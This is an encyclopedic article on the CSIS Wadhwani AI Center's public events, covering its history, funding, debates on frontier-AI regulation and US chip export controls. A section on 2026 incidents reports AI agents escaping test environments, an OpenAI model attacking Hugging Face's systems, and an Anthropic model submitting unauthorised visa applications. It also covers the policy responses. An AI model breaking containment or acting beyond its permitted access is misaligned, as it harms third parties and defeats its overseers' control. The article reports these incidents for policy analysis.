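# Public events of the CSIS Wadhwani AI Center

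## What the events are and how they work

The public events of the CSIS Wadhwani AI Center are talks, interviews and panel discussions about artificial intelligence policy, which the Center has held in Washington and online since April 2023. CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a nonprofit, bipartisan think tank that studies foreign policy and national security. According to CSIS's *Financial Information*, it has done this work since 1962 with money from individuals, foundations, companies and government agencies. Most of the Center's guests have had some role in policy, such as White House and Pentagon officials, members of Congress, company founders and civil servants from abroad. Some come to explain a policy within days of its release. For example, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House office that published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, discussed it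 at CSIS a week later.

### Origins

Gregory C. Allen, who hosted most of the early events, joined CSIS a year before the Center existed. CSIS hired him in April 2022 to direct a new AI Governance Project in its Strategic Technologies Program (CSIS, 2022). He had been director of strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a US Department of Defense (DOD) office that worked to speed up the military's use of AI, and before that had worked at the space company Blue Origin.

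On 3 April 2023 CSIS (2023) announced the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies, with Allen as founding director and a $5 million commitment from Romesh Wadhwani, a Silicon Valley software entrepreneur and CSIS trustee. Its job was to give officials research and recommendations on fast-moving technologies and their implications for US national security. The first event, CSIS's *Launch Event* (2023), took place that afternoon, when Allen and Wadhwani spent an hour discussing the Center's mission. By November 2024 Allen was introducing himself as director of the Wadhwani AI Center, the shorter name it has kept.

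### What counts as one of the events

The events have no numbering or fixed schedule, so the only workable way to define the series is as the public events that CSIS lists as hosted by the Center. The CSIS calendar marks each one with the line "Hosted by Wadhwani AI Center" under its title, as in CSIS's *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025), a conversation with the senior civil servant at India's information technology ministry. Events that the Center co-hosts also count. In January 2026, for example, the Center and CSIS's India chair convened a discussion of global AI policy, which the Wadhwani Foundation, the Center's donor, presents on its website in *Exploring Global AI Policy Priorities* (2026).

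The definition leaves out much of the Center's other public work. The AI Policy Podcast is a separate product, with a new episode every two weeks according to CSIS's *The AI Policy Podcast*. CSIS includes Allen's April 2025 testimony to Congress on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek among the Center's output, but the definition excludes it because Congress was the host. The definition also excludes AI events run by other parts of CSIS. John Hamre, then the president of CSIS, interviewed Jensen Huang, who founded and leads the chip designer NVIDIA, at CSIS on 3 December 2025, and CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025) does not mention the Center. The Strategic Technologies Program held its own discussion of data centres in June 2026, titled *Data Centers and the Future of AI Infrastructure* (CSIS, 2026).

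On 8 October 2026 the writer Jasmine Sun talked about the public backlash against data centres. CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center*, the running list of the Center's output, lists the conversation both as an event and as a podcast episode. It counts as one event here because it has an event entry. This rule is a little arbitrary. In April 2025 CSIS gave a podcast conversation with Andrew Freedman an event entry as well, but an episode two weeks earlier with Matt Sheehan on Chinese AI regulation got only a podcast entry. Nothing in the titles explains the difference.

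CSIS's *How Can the Future of AI Center Human Rights?* falls outside the series, although its subject would fit and a quick reader could mistake the verb "Center" in its title for part of a name. The invitation comes from the Human Rights Initiative, a separate programme that has existed since 2014, and CSIS's *Human Rights Initiative* lists the event, dated 10 November 2026, as the initiative's own.

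A single event can have several entries, so counting conversations gives a more accurate total than counting entries. The Kratsios interview, for example, has four. CSIS published an event page, a transcript and a podcast episode, then released the same recording a week later in another CSIS series as *Winning the AI Race featuring OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), with a new title and date.

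### A conference and an interview

The largest format is the conference. The Center marked its opening with a half-day one on 9 May 2023, and CSIS's *Launch Conference* (2023) sets out the programme:

| Time | Session | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 12:30 pm | Welcome | John Hamre, CSIS; Romesh Wadhwani, chairman of the AI company SymphonyAI |
| 12:50 pm | Message | Brad Smith, Microsoft |
| 1:00 pm | Keynote | Alexander Macgillivray, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) |
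| 1:45 pm | Message | Julie Sweet, Accenture |
| 1:50 pm | Panel on governance | William Carter, Google; Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI; Denise Zheng, Accenture. Moderator: John Costello, the Center's deputy director |
| 2:50 pm | Message | Nand Mulchandani, Central Intelligence Agency |
| 3:00 pm | Panel on warfare | Margie Palmieri and Schuyler Moore, both DOD. Moderator: Gregory Allen |
| 3:55 pm | Closing remarks, then a reception | |

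Nine people spoke, not counting the welcome and the moderators. Four worked for the government, four for companies and one, Finlay, for a nonprofit founded by large technology companies. According to the invitation, AI scholars would also speak, but nobody on the programme is listed with a university post. The governance panel had two company representatives and no government official, so only Macgillivray's keynote presented the government's side of that subject. The warfare panelists were all DOD staff. The Wadhwani Foundation, the donor's charity, sponsored the afternoon.

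Interviews with a single guest, which CSIS calls fireside chats, are far more common in the later record. CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025) gives a typical schedule: a coffee-hour reception at 9:45, opening remarks from two CSIS executives at 10:00, Allen's interview of about 45 minutes at 10:05, and a second reception at 10:50. Sometimes the audience also asks questions, as in CSIS's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), where the programme set aside time for them after Allen's own.

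An event's format affects how far its speakers' statements can be relied on. Panelists can challenge each other's claims immediately, but in an interview only the moderator, or an audience member with one question, can do so. A serving official presenting a policy also has little reason to dwell on its weak points. An interview is therefore good evidence of what an official or company wanted the public to understand, but weaker evidence that the claims are right.

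Some events combine the formats. In August 2026 the Center held a two-hour event on AI agents that had broken out of their test environments. CSIS's *AI Agent Containment Failures* (2026) lists a keynote from a member of Congress, a technical presentation and a panel of policy researchers.

### Attending, watching and checking

Each event has a page on the CSIS website with the date, the time in Washington, the speakers and a short description. People register there in advance for events with a live audience. When places run out or registration closes, as happened before the Kratsios interview, CSIS directs latecomers to a YouTube livestream. Other conversations are mainly online. For example, the invitation to CSIS's *Shield AI's Ryan Tseng on Building an Autonomous Future for the DOD* (2025) described only a livestreamed discussion. The videos remain available on demand afterwards, including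 the one from the first event in April 2023.

CSIS publishes transcripts on separate pages, usually under the same title as the event, with a version to download. For example, the transcript of *AI Transformation at the DOD* (2024), a conversation with the department's chief digital and AI officer, Radha Plumb, gives the event's date and a link to the full video at the top, and names the speaker at each change. A reader can check a quotation by finding the passage, making sure the guest rather than the interviewer said it, and listening to it in the video. Some events have no transcript, and the recording is then the only reliable source. CSIS had listed none for the Jasmine Sun conversation by the end of October 2026.

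CSIS staff write the description on an event page beforehand, so it describes what the organisers hoped the guest would talk about, not what the guest said. Job titles on these pages may also have changed since the event, because CSIS updates the contact details of its own people. The page for the May 2023 conference now lists Allen as a "Former Senior Adviser" at the bottom, while the programme higher up gives his title at the time, director of the Center.

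### Hosts and subjects

Allen was still director when he interviewed Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, on 1 May 2025. By 9 June, when he spoke with Tseng, he was a senior adviser. CSIS (2025) named Aalok Mehta the new director on 4 November. Mehta came from civilian technology policy. He had led work on responsible AI policy at Google, run US policy at OpenAI when it released ChatGPT, and before that worked on technology at the White House, the Federal Communications Commission and the House of Representatives.

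Allen stayed on as senior adviser and kept hosting the podcast. CSIS lists an episode of his from as late as 26 March 2026. He left that spring, introducing Mehta as the new host in a farewell episode, CSIS's *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*. He then founded Decision Tree Research, which SEMICON Taiwan's *Mr. Gregory Allen* describes as an independent firm working on the geopolitics of strategic technologies, and started his own show, The AI Power Podcast.

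A large share of the events from Allen's time are about the Pentagon. CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024) brought DOD officers and companies together in March to discuss how to spread AI across the department. The Plumb interview followed in July, and in November Allen talked with the former defence official Will Roper for CSIS's *The Past, Present, and Future of AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024). Autonomy, a term that comes up constantly in these events, means a machine's ability to carry out a task, such as navigating or selecting a target, without a person directing each step.

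The events also covered subjects other than defence. Senator Chuck Schumer launched his plans for AI legislation at a Center event in June 2023, according to CSIS, and an event in March 2025 dealt with Japan's AI policy. The planned subjects of the Wang interview included Scale AI's work with the US AI Safety Institute, a body within the federal standards agency NIST that tests AI models and writes guidance but cannot regulate. The government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later in 2025. Allen's best-known writing was about chips and export controls, which ban the sale or transfer of certain goods, software or technology abroad, or require a licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of these controls.

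When CSIS appointed Mehta, it set out an agenda that ran from data centres and frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time) to jobs and worker training. The events since then fit that agenda fairly well. They have covered India's AI summit, a national AI framework from the Trump administration, the escaped agents and the data centre backlash. CSIS still holds events on military subjects, but earlier ones often had a Pentagon official describing a Pentagon programme, while the two drone events in the 2026 listings, in April and September, are about Ukraine's and Russia's weapons.

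The change of director does not explain all of this. CSIS lists an event on the drone war in Ukraine for 28 May 2025, months before Mehta arrived, and agents escaping from their tests were news in 2026 regardless of who led the center.

### Money and the choice of speakers

CSIS says it publishes a list of donors every year and names the supporters of a specific project on the relevant publication or event page. CSIS's *Our Donors* covers gifts of $5,000 or more in the year to September 2025. CSIS's undated *Foundation and Nonprofit* lists the Wadhwani Foundation in the top band, $250,000 and up.

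CSIS discloses who funded an individual event in one sentence at the foot of the event's page. Wadhwani's charities paid for the two launch events. CSIS credits the Kratsios and Wang interviews to "general support to CSIS", meaning donations to the organisation as a whole, and the August 2026 event on AI agents drew on general funds of both CSIS and the Center. This is honest but not very informative, since general support could come from any of a long list of donors. CSIS can be more exact when one company pays for one event. It credits "the support of Amazon" for a discussion of data centres and US competitiveness that involved several other programmes. That funding was relevant to the audience because Amazon is one of the largest builders of data centres.

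People have long worried about such money at think tanks. A brief from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained US foreign policy, argues that funding from special interests raises questions of self-censorship and "perspective filtering", in which money affects which views get heard. For these events, the worry is that donations could make a company's executives more likely to be invited, so the company might not need to influence what anyone says.

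All four company speakers at the 2023 conference came from Microsoft, Google and Accenture. All three companies are in CSIS's *Corporations*, an undated list of corporate donors that also includes NVIDIA, Meta, the chip equipment maker ASML and several large weapons manufacturers. Wadhwani was a donor, trustee and speaker at the same time, while also chairing an AI company.

CSIS replies in *Ethics & Accountability* that it does not lobby or represent outside interests, that its scholars are free to reach their own conclusions, and that strict conflict-of-interest rules bind its staff. It also says that its scholars need to talk with people on all sides of an issue, which is a fair reason to invite executives whether or not their companies give money. CSIS already discloses funding below the $10,000 disclosure threshold that the Quincy Institute wants Congress to impose.

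The reply addresses research better than events, because a rule that protects what scholars write does not govern whom they invite to speak. Still, there is little evidence that donors influence the choice of speakers. The donor list includes well over a hundred companies, so any panel of large technology firms would overlap with it. Scale AI and Shield AI are not on the list, yet their leaders were each interviewed alone. Settling the question would require the names of people who declined or whom the Center considered and passed over, but its event pages list only those who spoke.

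## What governments should require of frontier AI developers

At Center events between June 2023 and December 2024, Senator Chuck Schumer and two Biden administration officials argued that making AI safer would also speed up innovation. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, said on 31 July 2024, "Safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation." In the same interview, CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), Allen compared AI to electric cars, saying far fewer people would buy one if it had a 10 percent chance of bursting into flames.

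If the argument is right, governments do not have to choose between safety and growth. Its premises are weaker than they sound, though.

Unsafe AI loses public trust only if people find out that it is unsafe. Unlike a car fire, a model's misbehaviour inside its developer's own systems may have no outside witnesses. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made this point after a series of incidents in 2026, citing Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research (CNAS, 2026). Greenblatt explains that companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders. The incidents the public hears about may therefore be only "the tip of the iceberg".

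When a product is useful, lost trust also slows adoption less than the argument suggests. Schumer warned in his speech that "we may not be able to move forward" unless users could find out why an AI system gave a particular answer (CSIS, 2023). A year later Kelly said that even some developers could not explain their models' outputs, yet Allen knew a world-class programmer who used such models all day. Distrust is more likely to slow adoption among buyers who would themselves be harmed by a failure, such as a bank worried about leaking its clients' data.

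Slow adoption reduces the money for innovation, but only after a delay. At CSIS's *International AI Policy* conference in December 2024, Allen said that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Amazon planned to spend a combined $300 billion on AI data centres and energy in 2025. Companies that spend this much are betting on future customers, so they can keep building for a while after current customers lose confidence.

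Even if every premise held, the argument would show only that accidents are bad for innovation. Whether a particular safety rule helps also depends on what it costs and how many accidents it prevents. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI, offered historical evidence at the same conference. Early railways had many accidents, he said, until companies and the government set safety standards together, and then trains ran faster. But this example supports a stronger policy than the one he was defending. Congress made air brakes and automatic couplers compulsory on interstate railways in 1893, whereas Buchanan stressed that the administration's approach to AI was non-regulatory.

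### Schumer's framework and what followed

Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, wanted legislation. On 21 June 2023 he launched his SAFE Innovation framework at CSIS. He called innovation its "North Star", and the letters of SAFE stood for the conditions he attached:

- **Security** meant keeping AI from helping hostile governments and criminals, and also protecting workers whose jobs it might replace.
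- **Accountability** covered harms such as tracking children, exploiting people with addictions, biased hiring and using artists' work without paying them.
- **Foundations** meant democratic ones, above all elections, which he feared fake videos could discredit as early as 2024.
- **Explainability** meant that a user could learn, in simple terms, where an answer came from and why the system chose it.

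Schumer thought explainability might be the hardest of these. He did not want to force companies to publish their algorithms, so he asked them to invent another way to explain answers.

He also thought that ordinary hearings, where each member of Congress asks questions for five minutes, were too slow for AI. He planned a series of "AI insight forums" for the autumn to bring together developers, scientists, workers, advocates and sceptics. The subjects included copyright, jobs, national security, privacy and doomsday scenarios. When Allen asked how long the legislation would take, Schumer declined to set a deadline but said that "months would be the proper timeline." He had warned in the speech that success was not guaranteed.

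The nine forums took place between September and December 2023. In May 2024, Schumer and three other senators published a roadmap that called for $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and left the writing of laws to the committees. Democrats lost their Senate majority that November. Congress has since passed narrower laws, such as the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

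By 2025 much of the debate in Congress was about removing rules. A draft of that year's budget bill would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, but the final version left this out. Kratsios told a Senate hearing that he was willing to work on Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act. According to Tech Policy Press, the act would let developers apply for waivers from federal regulations to test their products.

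Demands for stricter rules returned in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. Within days, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. The Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026) quoted Representative Greg Casar's complaint that AI was developing "with no real regulations to keep us safe". As of December 2026, three and a half years after Schumer's speech, the United States still has no comprehensive federal law on frontier models.

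### Testing without regulating

The executive branch moved faster. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and by the time of Kelly's interview the US AI Safety Institute, then a few months old, was working to implement it.

The institute planned to test frontier models before their release. The leading developers had promised to cooperate, but testing had not yet begun. Five days before the interview, the institute had published draft guidance on preventing the misuse of models for purposes such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices. Kelly said the institute also did its own research because much was still unknown, including which safeguards worked best. The institute's head of safety, Paul Christiano, co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

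None of this was binding. Allen suggested, and Kelly agreed, that the guidance might still work because a bank's chief technology officer could read it and ask Google or Microsoft for proof that they followed it before buying a model. In December, Buchanan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the institute examine models before release. He said some company employees welcomed the help because the government knew far more than they did about subjects such as biology.

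Kelly also wanted to connect the institute with similar ones abroad. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union had committed to a network of AI safety institutes. Allen explained that its purpose was for members to measure safety in the same way. Companies would then not need a separate testing operation for each government, even if, for example, the EU required a safety score of 10 and the United States only a 5. Kelly wanted the network to be decentralised and run by technical experts, who would share research and perhaps test open models together. The network first met in San Francisco that November.

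### The computing threshold

The Biden order did impose one duty on developers. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the government powers over industry, to require companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (single calculations, such as additions). Companies also had to report the results of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model behave dangerously. The government would keep the reports confidential. BIS was still writing the detailed rules when Kelly spoke, so she could not say whether companies would also have to report safety incidents.

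Computing power is a convenient trigger because a company can calculate it before training starts, and it gives some indication of what a model will be able to do. The research organisation Epoch AI calls it "a useful proxy" for capabilities, since models trained with more of it tend to score higher on benchmarks. Most models on the market in mid-2024 had used up to about 10^25 operations, so the order mainly concerned the next generation of models.

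An example shows where the proxy fails. A common rule of thumb puts a language model's training operations at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 21 trillion tokens, this gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2.1 × 10^13) ≈ 5 × 10^25

This is half the threshold, so the developer would not have had to report the model, even if it turned out to be better than any other at finding security holes in software. A mediocre model of the same size, trained on twice as much text, would have just crossed the threshold.

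Kelly's institute would have wanted to test the 5 × 10^25 model anyway. She said the institute was interested in any model with substantially better capabilities, and pointed out that some smaller, more efficient models were doing surprisingly well on science benchmarks.

Her approach is better at finding dangerous models but harder to turn into a law. Nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it, and the developer controls who can test it before release. The institute could accept this because companies worked with it voluntarily. But a legal duty needs a threshold that a company can check for itself. The EU's AI Act also uses a computing threshold, of 10^25 operations.

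### Will companies be careful without a law?

Schumer doubted that companies would restrain themselves voluntarily, especially while their rivals were free not to. Kelly, by contrast, said that industry "has a real incentive to get this right", because a serious failure could hold back innovation.

Each is right in some cases. Suppose a thorough safety test delays a model by two months. If skipping the test would harm the developer's own customers and drive them away, the developer has a good reason to run it. But if skipping it would harm strangers, or damage every AI company's reputation equally, a developer that runs the test bears the whole delay and gets only part of the benefit. Every company might prefer that they all run the test, yet still skip it as long as its rivals do. A law that requires all of them to run it solves this problem.

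CNAS (2025) argues that companies lack commercial incentives to manage risks to the country as a whole. Kelly partly agreed. When Allen asked why the government needed its own experts if industry already wanted to be safe, she replied that the stakes were very high and that protecting national security and public safety was a core job of government.

The best evidence for Kelly's view is that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to voluntary testing. But accepting free help from experts is easier than delaying a profitable model because of what the experts find.

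### Kratsios and the AI Action Plan

President Trump rescinded the Biden order on his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. On 30 July 2025, Kratsios told Allen that "fear" had driven almost all of the previous administration's AI policy. He said the government should still study the most serious risks, but that they should not dominate a strategy for winning the AI race.

The Action Plan therefore kept some of the work but changed its purpose. The institute continued as CAISI. Kratsios complained that nobody could define the "safety" in its old name, and wanted it to focus on measuring what models do. At the time, checking a model for biological risks meant having a biologist question it and look at the answers, which would be hard to standardise. He still wanted government experts to run such tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

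Kratsios preferred separate rules for each use of AI. He thought the Food and Drug Administration should regulate AI in medical diagnostics, for example, and the Department of Transportation should regulate self-driving cars, because those agencies already know the industries. He also wanted to stop states from passing their own AI laws. He argued that start-ups, unlike large companies, can't afford the lawyers they would need to comply with both California's rules and Colorado's. He admitted that the White House could do little about state laws without Congress.

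Kratsios called the 10^26-operation threshold arbitrary and said that over 33 models had already passed it, according to the CSIS transcript. That count is probably wrong. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold, so he may have confused the two. His general point is still fair, since any fixed threshold goes out of date as training runs grow. Kelly had also warned against looking only at a model's size.

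His description of Biden's policy as a "complete assault" on the industry is harder to defend, because for frontier developers that policy amounted to a confidential reporting requirement and voluntary testing.

His plan also has a gap. An agency such as the FDA can judge a medical product, but no sector regulator is responsible for the stage when a developer trains and tests a general-purpose model, before anyone has put it to a particular use. Blocking state laws before Congress has passed a federal one would widen the gap.

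The administration later considered much stricter rules. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, called for a system like the FDA's, in which developers would have to prove that models were safe before releasing them. The government also used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos off the market temporarily. The legal publication Lawfare warns that licensing could stifle innovation and hurt American companies in their competition with China. Kratsios had made a similar criticism of Biden.

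### The agent containment failures of 2026

An incident during an OpenAI test revived the debate in Congress. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software when they left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The immediate consequences were limited, but *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) pointed out that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been far worse. By late August, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also disclosed serious containment failures, in which AI agents got out of the environments meant to hold them.

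The Center and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) held an event about these failures on 24 August. CSIS had announced a keynote from Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a presentation from Hugging Face and an expert panel. According to LawAI (2026), Ian Reynolds gave the Hugging Face presentation, and Mehta moderated a panel of Helen Toner from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mackenzie Arnold from LawAI and Matt Pearl from CSIS. The programme included Hugging Face, the victim of the best-known incident, but none of the organisations whose agents had escaped.

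In the podcast version of CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures*, the panel spent about 12 of its 56 minutes on incident reporting, judging by the timestamps. The panelists discussed the limits of the current rules, how to make companies comply and how to prevent abuse of a reporting system. They also discussed who should be liable for crimes committed by AI agents, and safe harbours, which protect companies from liability under certain conditions. The timestamps list the topics but not what each panelist argued.

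In a statement in LawAI's account, Arnold said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and that the country needed mandatory incident reporting, with the power to investigate serious cases. Arnold also wanted the government to see more of how companies use their models internally and to be ready to respond before the next major incident.

The law at the time supports Arnold's complaint. According to a LawAI commentary, OpenAI may have had no legal duty to disclose the incident because state reporting laws arguably did not cover it, and those laws would have required very little information even if they had. California officials said the incident fell below their state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

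However, mandatory reporting gives companies a reason not to look too hard for incidents if they expect a lawsuit after every report. A safe harbour could reduce this problem, but if it is too generous, companies could escape responsibility simply by reporting an incident.

Dozens of technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, had already responded with a voluntary safety alliance. The consumer group Public Citizen rejected this approach in *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work*, arguing that voluntary initiatives cannot replace government action. CNAS wanted more capacity at CAISI to evaluate new risks and more funding for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

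In *Out of Bounds*, published on the day of the event, Mehta (2026) blames the Hugging Face incident on deep flaws in both the labs' cybersecurity and the regulation of AI. A short summary with the same title, from Observatorio Global UDLAP at a Mexican university, lists enforceable containment standards, mandatory reporting of breaches during tests and stronger requirements for evaluating models. It does not separate Mehta's recommendations from its own conclusions, so it is only a rough guide to what he proposed. Containment standards would go further than Arnold's reporting rules because they could prevent some escapes instead of only helping people learn from them. CAISI could write such standards but has no power to enforce them.

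In October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for doing so. But, as *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes, the practices that NIST and two security agencies published that month were voluntary. On 30 November companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

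## Chip export controls and cooperation with other governments

Most US rules for frontier developers are voluntary, but the government has had binding rules on the chips these developers depend on since 7 October 2022, when BIS began requiring licences to send China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Allen has defended these controls in his own writing and before Congress, so he was already a public supporter of them when he hosted the Center's events on the subject.

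### What the rules cover

Earlier US controls mostly singled out particular buyers, such as the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, or particular uses, such as weapons programmes. Many of the October rules applied to China as a whole. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, describe how they work:

- Companies need a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips.
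- They also need one to supply a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. For processors, "advanced" means a manufacturing process of 16 nanometres or below (a smaller number generally means a better chip). Memory chips have their own limits.
- US citizens and companies need a licence to help such a factory, even if they supply nothing American.
- Under the foreign direct product rule, some controls also cover goods that other countries make with US technology.

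BIS set the limit for chips badly at first. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded two numbers. One was a processing score of 4,800, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each value. The other was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. NVIDIA's H100 exceeded both, so the company made the H800 for China, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. Its processing score was:

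990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

This was over three times the limit, but the H800 was legal because of its slower connection. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, and the H800 then needed a licence too. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and added 140 companies to the Entity List of organisations that cannot receive certain goods without a licence.

### The case for the controls

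Allen argued at length for the controls before a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025, starting from the claim that advanced AI needs huge numbers of advanced chips. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen (2025) reports that the largest AI data centre had more than 200,000 of them in March 2025. At $25,000 to $60,000 each, the chips alone would cost $5 billion to $12 billion. He also quoted Liang Wenfeng, head of China's DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that his problem was the chip bans, not money.

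DeepSeek is also the best counterexample. Its R1 model was so much better than analysts expected that the Nasdaq share index fell 3.1 percent in a day. If good engineering can replace chips, withholding chips achieves less. But DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, which are good American chips, so R1 doesn't show what a Chinese company could do without them. American companies can also copy efficient methods and apply them to more chips. The claim still holds, although it supports using export controls to slow China down more than to shut it out.

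Withholding chips also works only if China cannot make its own. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes over 90 percent of those chips. But by 2022 China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, had produced 7-nanometre chips on older machines by printing each layer in several passes. According to CEPA, a think tank on European policy, ASML's chief executive at the time, Peter Wennink, said chips for military uses were already available in China. Allen replies that SMIC has not got past 7 nanometres in years. That is a handicap, but a state that subsidises its chipmakers can tolerate an expensive process.

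Enforcement is the weakest part of the case. AI chips are much easier to hide than factory machines, and lawmakers worry that Chinese companies buy them through intermediaries in Southeast Asia or use them remotely, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged it. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

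Defenders can answer that export controls make chips scarcer and more expensive even if some are smuggled. This is true, but how much the controls help depends on how many chips are smuggled, and public estimates of that vary widely.

Finally, the gain in security has to exceed the cost to Western companies. ASML sold €5.4 billion of its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines in 2020, which paid for research into new ones, according to Clingendael Spectator's *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy*. Allen answers that the controls moved demand elsewhere instead of destroying it. If the world needs a certain number of advanced chips and China can't make them, someone else will buy the machines and make the chips. ASML's finance chief has said that the company forecasts its sales from global demand, regardless of country. The same reasoning applies to NVIDIA while AI chips are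 in short supply.

Allen responds to a harder objection, that the controls push China to build a rival industry. He points out that China came to dominate solar cells and made rapid gains in electric cars without US export controls to provoke it. He thinks that if the United States offered to sell China nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy them and keep funding its own shipyards, and he expects it would do the same with chips.

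The submarine example is less useful than the solar one, because nobody thinks a country's submarine industry depends on export revenue the way a chip company does. Allen also concedes more than some defenders of the controls do. He says US action against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 made a "massive impression" on China's leaders, and that the controls increased China's desire for its own equipment. In 2019, before any significant controls applied to it, the memory maker YMTC had more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, working to remove American technology. Allen takes this as evidence that desire and progress are different. But YMTC acted out of fear of future controls, so the example also supports his critics.

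### What the allies wanted

In his foreword to a collection of essays on the controls, Allen warned that they would "most likely backfire" if other countries sold China what US companies no longer could. By then the United States had reached an agreement with the Netherlands and Japan. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* reports that some officials preferred to call it an "understanding".

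The Center presented the collection on 2 October 2023 at a CSIS event, *Allied Perspectives on Semiconductor Export Controls*. Allen was scheduled to discuss the controls, followed by a panel of six authors. Kazuto Suzuki, who wrote the Japanese essay, was not on the panel, although Japan was one of the two countries whose help Washington most needed.

*The Post-October 7 World*, a collection of essays by Allen, Yeon and colleagues, shows that the allies mostly shared Washington's worry about China's army but disagreed with Washington over how much trade to give up. The Biden administration wanted "as large a lead as possible" in some technologies, while most allies wanted to block military uses and otherwise keep selling.

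South Korea had a lot to lose from the export controls. China and Hong Kong bought 60 percent of its chip exports, and Samsung and SK Hynix both make memory chips in China. Wonho Yeon explained that outdated memory hardly sells, so a factory that cannot upgrade its machines will eventually have to close. He wanted a gradual exit planned with the United States, and continued sales to China to pay for research. The United States had also left South Korea out of its talks with the Netherlands and Japan, and Yeon said this should never happen again.

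Rem Korteweg doubted that the Netherlands would have adopted its new licensing rules without American pressure. The rules did not name China, and officials would judge each application separately. The government announced the details in June 2023, but the rules did not take effect until September, and Chinese customers stockpiled in the meantime. ASML's sales to China rose by almost 65 percent in the first half of the year, to $2.58 billion. Dutch and American rules have since moved closer. The Netherlands took over the licensing of two ASML machines that the United States had already blocked for Chinese customers, according to Techzine's *Dutch government ‘harmonizes’ ASML restrictions with US*.

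As a warning, Suzuki cited Japan's 2019 decision to make it harder to export hydrogen fluoride, a chemical used in chipmaking, to South Korea during a political dispute. South Korean companies responded by expanding their own production. Japan still added 23 items to its control list in 2023 because it wanted to support its ally, the United States, and saw a security need.

Chau-Chyun Chang, writing about Taiwan, was the most pessimistic, expecting the controls to work in the short to medium term but then leave China with an independent chip industry. German companies were barely affected, but Julian Ringhof and Jan-Peter Kleinhans reported that the German government feared developing countries would see such controls as a Western attempt to hold them back. Francesca Ghiretti and Antonia Hmaidi worried about the United States making deals with individual EU members, because China could then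 retaliate against one country at a time.

These differences matter more than gaps in the allies' laws. Allen and Goldston found that allies often have no equivalent of the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule, but can generally restrict advanced chips and equipment if they choose to. They may lack the willingness, or enough staff to enforce the rules.

### The Estevez interview

Alan Estevez had run BIS for almost three years when Allen interviewed him on 14 January 2025, six days before President Biden left office. The transcript, CSIS's *Reflecting on the Commerce Department’s Role in Protecting Critical Technology* (2024), misprints the year.

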